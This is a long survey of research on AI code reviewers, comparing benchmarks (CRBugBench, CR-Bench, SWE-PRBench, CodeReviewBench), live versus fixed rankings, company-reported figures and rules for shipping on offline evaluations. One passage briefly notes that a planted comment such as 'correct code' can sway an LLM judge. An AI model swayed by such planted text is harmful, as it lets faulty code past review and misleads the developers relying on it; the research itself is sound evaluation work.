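| Does the issue require the tested behavior? | Wrong patches | Opus accepted | Sonnet accepted | Haiku accepted |
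|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 14 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| No failing test (label changed to wrong) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Without the 32 disputed patches, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of 23 wrong patches (35%), Sonnet 9 (39%) and Haiku 11 (48%). The findings about effort also become uncertain, partly because 23 patches is too small a sample. Every model still accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, but none of the differences met the study's standard for significance. The researchers could also no longer show that medium effort was nearly as good as high.

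If the 32 disputed patches are acceptable, Opus was right to accept 17 of them but wrong to reject the other 15. Its false rejection rate at high effort would then rise from 2 of 35 (6%) to 17 of 67 (25%). So Opus either missed many defects or rejected a fair number of good patches, depending on whether the disputed labels are correct.

These 32 patches are best treated as unresolved, however, rather than correct. An issue rarely lists everything a maintainer would insist on, so a patch that meets the written request can still be faulty. The coding also comes from one model, which wrote a third of the reviews, and no person has checked it.

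### Defects that the reviewer described but let through

A reviewer can accept a wrong patch because it missed the defect, or because it identified the defect but judged it unimportant. To tell these apart, Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 compare each review's text with the behavior that made the patch wrong.

Across the nine settings, the reviewers rejected wrong patches 205 times. In 146 of these (71%), they named the defect that the strengthened test checks for, and in another 23 they named part of it. In the remaining 36 they cited something else, which may also have been a real problem. Of all 232 rejections, including those of correct patches, 216 were easy to verify because they came with a specific input and its result or with a command that the reviewer had run.

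Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect in their feedback. At high effort, Opus named the defect in 36 of the 55 wrong patches (65%), including 22 of the 30 it rejected and 14 of the 25 it accepted. If it had rejected those 14, its false acceptance rate would have been 20% instead of 45%.

These acceptances may have been reasonable, since the prompt told reviewers to pass a patch that met the issue's requirements. But a team that gates patches on the verdict alone would miss those 14 warnings, which a developer reading the comments could act on.

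The reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times, but few of these rejections were baseless. Eighteen pointed to a real defect that the official fix shares, five to a real defect outside the scope of the issue, and one to a real defect within it. One reported a defect that does not exist, and the other two could not be verified. As with Farrag's reference solutions, many apparent false alarms were accurate observations about code that the benchmark treats as correct. However, language models from the same family as the reviewers classified all the rejections after the main results were known, so the exact counts need a human check.

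### Bugs from the history of real projects

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes CRBugBench, a benchmark that avoids part of the labeling problem by using bugs that developers found and fixed. Of its 1,800 review tasks, 1,000 come from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private codebases at a large company.

Each task is a past pull request that contained a known bug. Human reviewers pointed out half of the open-source bugs before the merge, and the pull request authors then fixed them. The researchers found the other half by tracing lines repaired in later bug fixes back to the pull requests that had introduced them. Language models filtered out unsuitable cases. The researchers checked 40 of the resulting bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have found.

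The reviewer gets the project, the change and its description, but no hint that there is a bug. It writes a list of comments, starting with the most serious. Three language models then decide by majority whether any comment identifies the known bug. The table shows results on the open-source tasks.

| Reviewer | Found before merge: first comment | Found before merge: top five comments | Found after merge: first comment | Found after merge: top five comments | Cost per task |
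|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.3% | 79.6% | 36.2% | 64.2% | $3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.6% | $1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 65.6% | 29.6% | 49.0% | $1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5% | 63.9% | 30.0% | 47.8% | $0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0% | 43.0% | 17.6% | 23.0% | $0.2 |

The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and more than a third of those they found only later. The bugs found later are probably harder, because human reviewers had already missed them. Averaged over both groups, the share of bugs caught in the top five comments rose quickly, from 48% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 72% for Opus 5 in July.

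Part of Opus 5's lead comes from writing more. It made about six comments per review, compared with about three for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its first comment was only slightly more likely to identify the bug than theirs. Every task contains a bug, so the benchmark has no clean changes on which to count false alarms, and it can't show how many of the extra comments were wrong.

The reviewer in CRBugBench never gives a verdict, so a miss there also differs from a false acceptance. The reviewer may have objected to the change for another reason, or found the bug but not considered it serious enough to block a merge. The closest equivalent in the study by Shen and colleagues is the share of wrong patches whose defect Opus 5.5 named in either kind of review, which was 65%. This is almost the same as Opus 5's 64% on bugs found after the merge. The models and tasks differ, so the match may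 be a coincidence, but it suggests that the two studies' results are closer than their headline figures imply.

### Which bugs reviewers miss

To find out what makes a bug hard to catch, Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature of a pull request while holding the others constant. They report the effects as odds ratios, where a ratio below 1 means reviewers are less likely to catch the bug.

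| Feature | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Larger change (one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale) | 0.59 |
| Each additional kind of content changed, such as tests or settings | 0.80 |
| The change fixes a bug, rather than adding a feature | 0.52 |
| The bug affects usability, rather than basic function | 0.45 |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 |
| The bug is visible in the changed lines alone | 2.62 |

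Suppose a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a bug, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In a change that is one standard deviation larger, the odds fall to 1.5 × 0.59 = 0.89, or a 47% chance. If the bug is visible in the changed lines alone, the odds rise to 1.5 × 2.62 = 3.9, or about 80%. These are associations in past data, so splitting a large pull request into small ones might help less than this calculation implies. The programming language and the size of the whole project had no clear effect.

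Whether a bug is visible in the changed lines is the strongest factor in the table. A bug that isn't visible there may depend on how another file uses a function, on the rules of an external library, or on what happens when the program runs. Such bugs are more common in the private codebases, where 23% of bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Reviewers also caught fewer bugs in the private codebases, by up to 25.5 percentage points. The difference in visibility alone explains about a fifth of this drop. The models had also never seen the private code in training, which may explain some of the rest.

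Six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of their reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and only 8% of their steps ran code. Running code was sometimes decisive. In one task, Opus 5 installed the build tools and proved that a required file was missing from the finished program.

The models missed other bugs because the descriptions were misleading. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model accepted the code. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it. Earlier experiments had shown that a comment such as "correct code" can sway a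 judge, and these cases show that an honest but mistaken description can too.

The low odds for bug-fixing changes may have a similar cause. Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers focus on whether the reported problem is gone and pay less attention to what else the fix might break. The patches Shen and colleagues used were also attempts to resolve reported issues, so they may belong to this harder group.

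### Why the miss rates differ so much

The next table puts the main results in order of how many bugs the reviewers missed.

| Bugs | Outcome of ordinary tests | Code under review | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in short programs (Farrag) | Nearly all fail | One function | 1% |
| Planted in hardware modules (Mahmud) | Fail | One module | 1.8% |
| Made by models writing the same modules (Mahmud) | Fail | One module | 5.6% |
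| Found after merge (CRBugBench, Opus 5) | Already merged | Change to a full project | 36% |
| Hidden in reference solutions (Farrag) | Pass | One function | About 40% |
| Made by coding agents (Shen and colleagues, Opus at high effort) | Pass | Patch in a full project | 45% |

Planted bugs are easier to find than real ones, but this explains only a small part of the gap. In Mahmud's comparison of both kinds on the same 42 hardware designs, twelve reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 real ones. A planted bug is often a single wrong operator or variable, which stands out more than a mistake in code that a model wrote to look right. The Python programs that Jin and Chen assembled have similar planted bugs, such as a missing condition or a wrong value. Yet in a set of 114 hardware bugs, most of them real, Claude Haiku 5.5 missed only 4.

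Judges accept wrong code much more often when it has already passed a set of tests. All of Mahmud's faulty modules failed their tests, as did all of the planted bugs in MBPP, once Farrag got its tests to run, and 152 of the 164 in HumanEval. The wrong patches that Shen and colleagues used had all passed the original tests, so only the subtler mistakes were left.

Farrag's data support this explanation. The reviewers that missed 1% of planted bugs accepted about 40% of the defective reference solutions, which had passed the available tests. These programs are as short as the ones with planted bugs, so reviewers can have a high miss rate even on small programs. Length and missing context still make bugs harder to find, as the CRBugBench results show, but they can't be the main reason for the difference between 1% and 40%.

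Labels explain another part of the gap, though it is hard to say how much. Removing the disputed patches lowers Opus's rate from 45% to 35%. Opus missed only one of the six patches whose issue clearly requires the tested behavior, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. In Mahmud's study, most of the 12 models at first seemed to miss 30 to 50% of the bugs from one code generator. All of these apparent misses came from three of the six mislabeled pairs that Mahmud removed before the final analysis.

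Difficult bugs and disputed labels probably have the same cause. Developers tend to test the behavior that an issue clearly asks for, so a patch that passes their tests but fails stronger ones is likely to go wrong in an unusual case. People may disagree about whether the patch had to handle that case. Farrag's reference solutions have the same problem, since 29 of the 79 defective ones fail only at numeric limits.

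If a team runs its tests before the LLM review, the relevant figures are those for bugs that pass tests. A benchmark of planted bugs mostly measures whether the reviewer can find mistakes that the tests would already have caught. It is more informative for a team with few tests, although that team's real bugs would still be harder to spot than planted ones.

### An experiment that would decide it

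No study has yet varied the source of the bugs, the amount of code and the labels separately. One could do so by giving the same reviewers four versions of a change for every issue:

- the official fix
- the official fix with a planted bug
- an agent's patch that fails the project's own tests
- an agent's patch that passes the project's tests but fails stronger ones

Where the change affects a single function, the reviewers would see it both inside the full project and on its own with a complete description. Developers who know the project would decide whether each version is acceptable before seeing any verdicts. The researchers would report separately any cases these developers can't settle. The issues should come from new or private code so that no model could have memorized the fix. The researchers should score each review separately for its verdict and for whether it names the defect.

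Running the models would be cheap, since the 810 reviews by Shen and colleagues cost about $33. Finding enough undisputed defects would be harder. In that study, only 6 of 52 wrong patches that passed the tests clearly violated their issue. At that rate, researchers would need about 870 such test-passing wrong patches to get 100 clear cases. SWE-bench Verified can't supply that many at one patch per issue, because the stronger tests exposed wrong patches for only 251 of its issues.

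If reviewers still accepted around 40% of the patches that developers had confirmed as wrong, but almost none of those with planted bugs, how researchers select bugs would explain most of the puzzle. If reviewers accepted only a few percent of the patches confirmed as wrong, that would mean most of the 45% came from disputed labels. If they caught planted bugs in isolated functions but missed the same bugs inside the full project, the amount of code would matter more than current evidence suggests.

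## Whether benchmark results predict what helps developers

A reviewer that catches more bugs can still be less useful, because developers have to read everything it writes. The third point of dispute is therefore whether a fixed benchmark ranks reviewers the way real use does. Rankings of general-purpose judges already change from one benchmark to another. In code review, there is also no test to run on a comment to find out whether it was worth making, so each benchmark needs some other way to decide.

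### Two fixed tests and what they treat as noise

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built *CR-Bench* from the reported issues in SWE-bench, the larger collection behind SWE-bench Verified. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, as in part of CRBugBench. They then used a language model to discard bugs that a careful reviewer could not have been expected to notice. This left 584 pull requests with one known bug each, plus a hand-checked set of 174.

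A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorts every comment into one of three categories. A "bug hit" identifies the known bug, a "valid suggestion" makes some other sound and significant point, and "noise" is wrong, irrelevant or insignificant. Two of the measures are:

- Precision = bug hits ÷ all comments
- Usefulness rate = (bug hits + valid suggestions) ÷ all comments

When GPT-5.2 reviewed the 174 pull requests in a single pass, its precision was 3.6% and its usefulness rate was 83.6%. The published rates imply about 1,320 comments, or seven to eight per pull request. Each pull request had only one known bug, so a reviewer that wrote this many comments and found every known bug would still have a precision of only 13%.

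Precision and usefulness can also rank reviewers in opposite orders. In a second set-up, the researchers prompted GPT-5.2 to go back over the code and look for bugs it had missed. Recall rose from 27% to 33% and precision from 3.6% to 5.1%, but usefulness fell because the share of noise more than doubled, from 16% to 34%.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compares AI review comments with those that human reviewers wrote on 350 pull requests before the merge. A judge, GPT-5.2, labels an AI comment "confirmed" if it raises the same issue as a human comment, "plausible" if it is correct but raises an issue the human reviewers did not, and "fabricated" if it is factually wrong or refers to code the model was not shown. The overall score gives the most weight to recall (0.40) and precision (0.25), and subtracts 0.25 times the fabricated share. Plausible comments incur a penalty only when they exceed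 70% of the total.

Given only the changed lines and a short summary, eight models found 21 to 31% of the issues people had raised. Most of these models, such as GPT-4o, are now well behind the best. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because Kumar checked only 30 of the judge's decisions against the written rules (a kappa of 0.75).

The same comment can therefore count as useful in one benchmark and as an error in another. The last column of this table shows how a third benchmark, CodeReviewBench, treats comments in live use.

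| Comment | CR-Bench | SWE-PRBench | CodeReviewBench, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and important, but not on the list; developer ignores it | Valid suggestion | Plausible | Error |
| Correct but trivial; developer ignores it | Noise | Plausible | Error |
| Correct but trivial; developer makes the change | Noise | Plausible | Success |
| Factually wrong; developer ignores it | Noise | Fabricated | Error |

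Practical advice from a fixed test may not apply to real workflows either. All eight models Kumar tested scored lower when the prompt also included surrounding code and test outlines, so Kumar recommends showing a reviewer only the change. Trębacz reports the opposite for GPT-5, which caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code. The results probably differ because Kumar's models received fixed excerpts, while GPT-5 could look up what it needed.

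### Matching comments to what developers did next

Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) object in *CodeReviewBench* that the people who write such lists are outsiders, just like the AI reviewers. The developer who wrote the pull request decides what is worth fixing. Their benchmark therefore treats a comment as useful if the developer acts on it.

Every day, the software searches GitHub's public activity record for merged pull requests on which any of 25 AI review tools has commented. It has analyzed more than 500,000 of them, and 18 tools have enough data for stable scores. An LLM judge, GPT-5 Nano, works in three steps:

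1. It reads the original change and the tool's comments, and lists each suggestion that calls for action.
2. It reads the changes made after the review, and lists each issue that the developer fixed.
3. It decides which suggestions match a fix. Partial overlap is enough.

Suppose a tool makes four suggestions about the fix for the online shop's discount codes. The developer acts on two of them and also fixes a problem that the tool did not mention. Precision is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%, and recall is 2 ÷ 3 = 67%. The benchmark combines the two in a score called F1:

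F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 57%. F1 is always closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a tool can't get a high F1 by commenting on almost nothing or on everything.

In more than half of the pull requests, no person did anything after the tool's review. The developer may have judged the comments useless or never read them. Zhang and colleagues remove most of these cases with a series of cumulative filters.

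| Filter | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Exclude pull requests that bots opened | 89% |
| Keep at most 50 for each combination of author, project and tool | 84% |
| Require a human comment or new commit after the review | 41% |
| Optional: require several human contributors to the project | 20% |
| Optional: require a human reviewer other than the author | 9% |

The default filters stop at 41%. Tool rankings stayed similar under all six settings, with rank correlations of at least 0.78 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order).

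CodeReviewBench also has a fixed part, in which every tool reviews the same 50 pull requests and a judge compares the tools' comments with 136 issues that experts listed. The tools' ranking on this part can be compared with their ranking in live use.

### Agreement on precision but not on F1

Eleven tools appear in both parts.

| Measure | Rank correlation between live and fixed results | p-value |
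|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Recall | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| F1 | −0.05 | 0.87 |

Developers thus tend to act more on comments from tools that match the experts' list more often. This supports using a fixed test to identify tools that waste developers' time. With only 11 tools, though, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 0.12 to 0.94, so the test can separate good tools from poor ones but can't rank tools of similar quality.

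Zhang and colleagues had expected recall to transfer less well, because the two parts count different things as a miss. In live use, an issue the tool didn't flag counts as a miss only if the developer fixes it after the review. A real bug that nobody notices or that the developer puts off doesn't count, though experts may list it. The developer may also fix something specific to the project that no outsider would have listed.

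A tool can also influence its own live recall. If a developer fixes only the one problem that a tool points out, the tool's recall is 100%, however many bugs remain. Live recall is therefore a poor guide to how many bugs get through review.

F1 shows no agreement between the two parts even though precision and recall each show some, probably because F1 stays close to whichever of them is lower. In live use that is usually recall, so tools with high recall get a high F1, while on the expert set it is usually precision, so tools with high precision do. An invented example with two tools shows the effect.

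| | Cautious tool: precision | Cautious tool: recall | Cautious tool: F1 | Talkative tool: precision | Talkative tool: recall | Talkative tool: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live use | 70% | 35% | 47% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Expert set | 45% | 40% | 42% | 30% | 55% | 39% |

The cautious tool has the higher precision in both settings and the talkative tool the higher recall, yet their F1 ranks are reversed.

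Noise probably contributes too. Half of 30 commercial systems had F1 scores between 37% and 47% on the expert set, and with only 50 pull requests, chance can shift a system's score by several points. The F1 result is therefore weak evidence that live use and fixed tests give really different results for overall quality. But it shows that a team shouldn't choose a reviewer by its F1 rank on a small benchmark.

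F1 also gives equal weight to precision and recall. In live use, Greptile ranks second of the 11 tools when precision gets more weight and seventh when recall does, while CodeRabbit goes from eighth to first. A team that wants few interruptions should therefore choose a different tool from a team that wants to catch as many problems as possible.

### Gaps in the expert list

The expert list leaves out real issues. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar comments from 20 tools and found 41 concerns that at least three unrelated tools had raised but the list omitted, equal to about 30% of the list's length. Many of those they inspected were real bugs, including one, found by five tools, that let attackers insert malicious code into a web page. Others were minor, and several tools may make the same mistake, so the number of missing bugs is uncertain.

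Such gaps lower a tool's measured precision, because the benchmark counts correct comments as errors. Suppose a tool writes 140 comments, of which 60 match the list and 15 identify real issues missing from it. Its measured precision is 60 ÷ 140 = 43%, but 75 ÷ 140 = 54% of its comments are right. Gaps usually make recall look too high, because the tool isn't penalized for missing an unlisted bug. If all 41 concerns were real and the tool had found 15 of them, its recall would fall from 60 ÷ 136 = 44% to 75 ÷ 177 = 42%. The bias varies between tools, so it can change their rankings, and it most disadvantages tools that are good at finding what the experts overlooked.

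The list also includes some doubtful issues. Six of them were not raised by any of the 20 tools, and four of those six were minor points of style. At least three others were wrong or debatable, such as an objection to a method that the developer had left unfinished on purpose.

### Large changes and different products

In live use, F1 falls as pull requests grow, from 62.5% for changes of up to 50 lines to 34.8% for those of 1,000 lines or more. Recall falls from 60% to 26%, while precision falls from 67% to 57%. All the tools show a similar decline, and the study of real pull requests described earlier also found that bugs were harder to catch in larger changes.

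Part of the decline may come from how the tool is scored. Developers probably make more fixes after reviews of large pull requests, and every fix the tool did not suggest lowers its recall. The judge may also make more mistakes on long changes. Either way, a team that often merges very large changes should expect a below-average score.

A model's results do not necessarily apply to a product built on it. Zhang and colleagues ran a simple review system on the expert set with three combinations of models. It found 48 issues with each combination, though not the same ones. In a different system, which sent the code to a model only once, switching models changed recall by up to 15 points. How much the model matters seems to depend on the software around it.

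### What a developer's response can and cannot show

The live benchmark still relies on an LLM judge, GPT-5 Nano, to decide whether a fix matches a comment. Experts repeated 125 of these decisions. They were unsure about 14 and agreed with the judge on 95 of the other 111 (85.6%). The check covered only the matching step, not whether the judge had listed the suggestions and fixes correctly. It also included no change longer than 399 lines, so it doesn't measure how well the judge works on the largest pull requests.

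An ignored comment may still be right. The developer may agree with it but have more urgent work, or may fix the problem in a later pull request, which the benchmark doesn't track. Even a considered rejection can be wrong. In a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz described dismissing a comment, then finding after an hour of checking that it was correct. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to assess comments also found it hard to judge code they did not maintain, so expert labels can also be wrong.

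Developers rarely explain why they ignore a comment. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,791 comments by AI agents on open-source Python projects. Of the 15,652 that remained unresolved, 1,056 (7%) had received a reply. The researchers read 470 of these discussions and found that the most common reasons were incorrect suggestions and deliberate design choices, though developers who didn't reply may have had other reasons.

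The study also found that including a ready-made code change was the best predictor that a comment would be resolved. Long and complex comments were resolved less often. A trivial correction that takes one click may therefore score better than a warning about a serious flaw that would take a day to fix. A company that trained its reviewer on developers' responses could end up with more trivial corrections.

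Cynthia and colleagues mostly counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its discussion as resolved on GitHub, but that does not prove the problem is gone. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less but accepts −3. If a developer only reformats the line, GitHub labels the comment "outdated" even though the function behaves as before. A later fix might reject negative numbers but still accept zero. Even after a complete fix, a change elsewhere in the program could bring the bug back.

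Alenezi tested a rule that treats a review comment as resolved once its line has changed, using artificial histories of small Python programs with 441 review concerns. The rule was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still present. This figure does not apply to real projects, because Alenezi built the histories to include such failures. CodeReviewBench is less prone to this error because its judge reads the later changes, but it accepts a partial match and does not run the code.

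Zhang and colleagues also had experts rate 150 comments, and report that tools with more accurate comments had higher live precision (again a rank correlation of 0.69). This is weaker support than it seems, because some comments counted as accurate partly because a developer had acted on them, which is also what live precision measures. Of the 91 comments counted as real issues, the experts rated only 36 as fully accurate. The researchers counted the other 55 because the expert had called them partly accurate and noted that a later commit had fixed the issue. The comparison with the expert list does not have this problem.

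Teams also choose their own tools, so each tool reviews different code, which makes the tools harder to compare. When the researchers adjusted for nine features, including the size of the change and the programming language, the precision advantage of one tool, Devin, shrank from 11.5 points to 4.6. The overall ranking of the tools changed little (a rank correlation of 0.86), but the adjustment cannot account for features that nobody recorded. The data also come only from public projects.

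Some of the authors have a commercial interest in the results. Most work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark. One works for Greptile and another for Augment, both of which sell tools the benchmark ranks. The expert set builds on data that these two companies released, which the researchers say they audited and revised. They have published the code, the prompts, the expert set and a sample of the live data, so others can check much of the work.

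### Figures from AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on the AI code reviewers they use internally. According to Trębacz, developers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate is 46% on pull requests written entirely by its coding agent, Codex, and 53% on those written by people. More than 80% of reactions to the comments are positive. The same reviewer can therefore look about 50% or 80% useful, depending on whether we count code changes or reactions. Reactions come only from people who choose to click, so the rate of code changes is probably the better measure.

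OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision, because developers stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz expresses the value of a comment as:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 30. A warning about a bug that would waste ten hours saves 2.4 hours on average, even if it has only a 30% chance of being right (0.3 × 10 − 0.25 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 2.4). A comment about a typo that would waste six minutes loses 0.21 hours on average, even with a 90% chance of being right (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.21). Precision and F1 would rank the typo comment higher because neither measures how much time a mistake wastes.

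Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its reviewer. This shows that the tool comments often, but it doesn't show whether the comments help. The article also reports that engineers mark less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that a finding counts as incorrect when an engineer closes the comment without fixing the problem. Findings that everyone ignores aren't counted, so the true error rate could be much higher.

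Anthropic's reviewer averages 7.5 findings on changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on those under 50. It therefore averages fewer than one finding per 100 lines on the large changes and more than one on the small ones. This is consistent with the drop in recall on large pull requests, although large changes may also contain more routine code. Anthropic attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to each comment and uses the counts to tune the reviewer, so the developer responses used to evaluate the tool now also change it.

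Neither company has published a comparison in which randomly chosen pull requests went without the AI reviewer. Their figures show that developers often act on the comments, but not how many bugs the reviewers prevent.

### When an offline result can replace a live trial

A team that changes its reviewer's prompt or model has to decide whether a better benchmark score is enough reason to release the new version. The alternative is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users or pull requests to each version and compares the results. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that an offline test can replace an A/B test only if past changes in its score have predicted changes in the live outcome. A judge that agrees with human labels or a benchmark that ranks different models correctly may still fail this requirement.

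The agreement on precision in CodeReviewBench is about how different tools rank, so it does not meet the requirement either. A smaller result comes closer to meeting it. Zhang and colleagues detected eight sudden shifts in tools' live F1 and had expert-set results from before and after five of them. In all five, the expert-set score moved in the same direction as live F1. F1 on the expert set may therefore track updates to one tool better than it ranks different tools. But the researchers looked only at updates that were followed by a visible change in live results, so they could not tell how often an offline gain makes no difference in use.

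Schultzberg's rule needs a record of similar past updates, each with an offline and a live result. From this record, the team estimates the probability that a new update will fail to improve the live outcome. The team releases the update if this probability is at most 10%, drops it if the probability is at least 90%, and runs an A/B test otherwise.

In an invented example about a customer-support agent, offline effects explain 60% of the variation in live effects, and the record gives this forecast:

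expected live gain = 0.05 + 0.093 × (offline gain − 0.5)

The forecast of an update's live gain has a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. An offline gain of 2 points gives an expected live gain of 0.19 points and a 19% chance of no improvement, so the update needs an A/B test. The team can skip the test only if the offline gain is at least 2.94 points. Under this rule, the team would release 14% of updates without a test, drop 6%, and test the other 80%.

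The forecast's reliability depends on the record of past updates behind it. When Schultzberg simulated records of 100 past updates with a target risk of 5%, the actual error rate exceeded the target in 20% of the records. Few teams will have even 100 comparable updates to their code reviewer.

An LLM judge can create a further problem if it treats the old and new versions differently. Suppose an update raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge accepts 5% of bad answers from both versions, but it accepts 90% of good answers from the old version and only 87% from the new one, perhaps because their style is less familiar.

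| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are good | 63% | 65% |
| Good answers that the judge accepts | 90% | 87% |
| Bad answers that the judge accepts | 5% | 5% |
| All answers that the judge accepts | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The last row comes from adding accepted good and bad answers. For the new version, this is 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30%. The judge reports a loss of 0.25 points. Schultzberg's formula gives the same result in one line:

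apparent change = 0.85 × 2.0 − 3 × 0.65 = −0.25

The 0.85 is the judge's separation (J) on the old version, 0.90 − 0.05. The second term is the effect of the judge accepting three points fewer of the new version's good answers. If the judge had been equally accurate on both versions, the measured gain would have shrunk to 1.7 points but stayed positive. A larger test would only make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion. People have to label a sample of answers from both versions to detect the problem.

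Even a precise offline test can measure the wrong thing. Schultzberg applied the method to 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and differences in these ratings explained about 2% of the variation in how headlines affected clicks. The rule would have required an offline gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline needed a live test. A benchmark of known bugs could have a similar problem if developers mostly want help with something else.

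A team that releases updates based only on offline results stops collecting the live results that justified relying on them. If offline results later become worse at predicting live ones, the team won't be able to tell from its data. Schultzberg recommends still A/B testing a random share of the updates that pass the offline test. For an LLM code reviewer, the team could assign pull requests at random to the old and new versions, compare how many comments lead to fixes, and have people check a sample of the comments that developers ignored.
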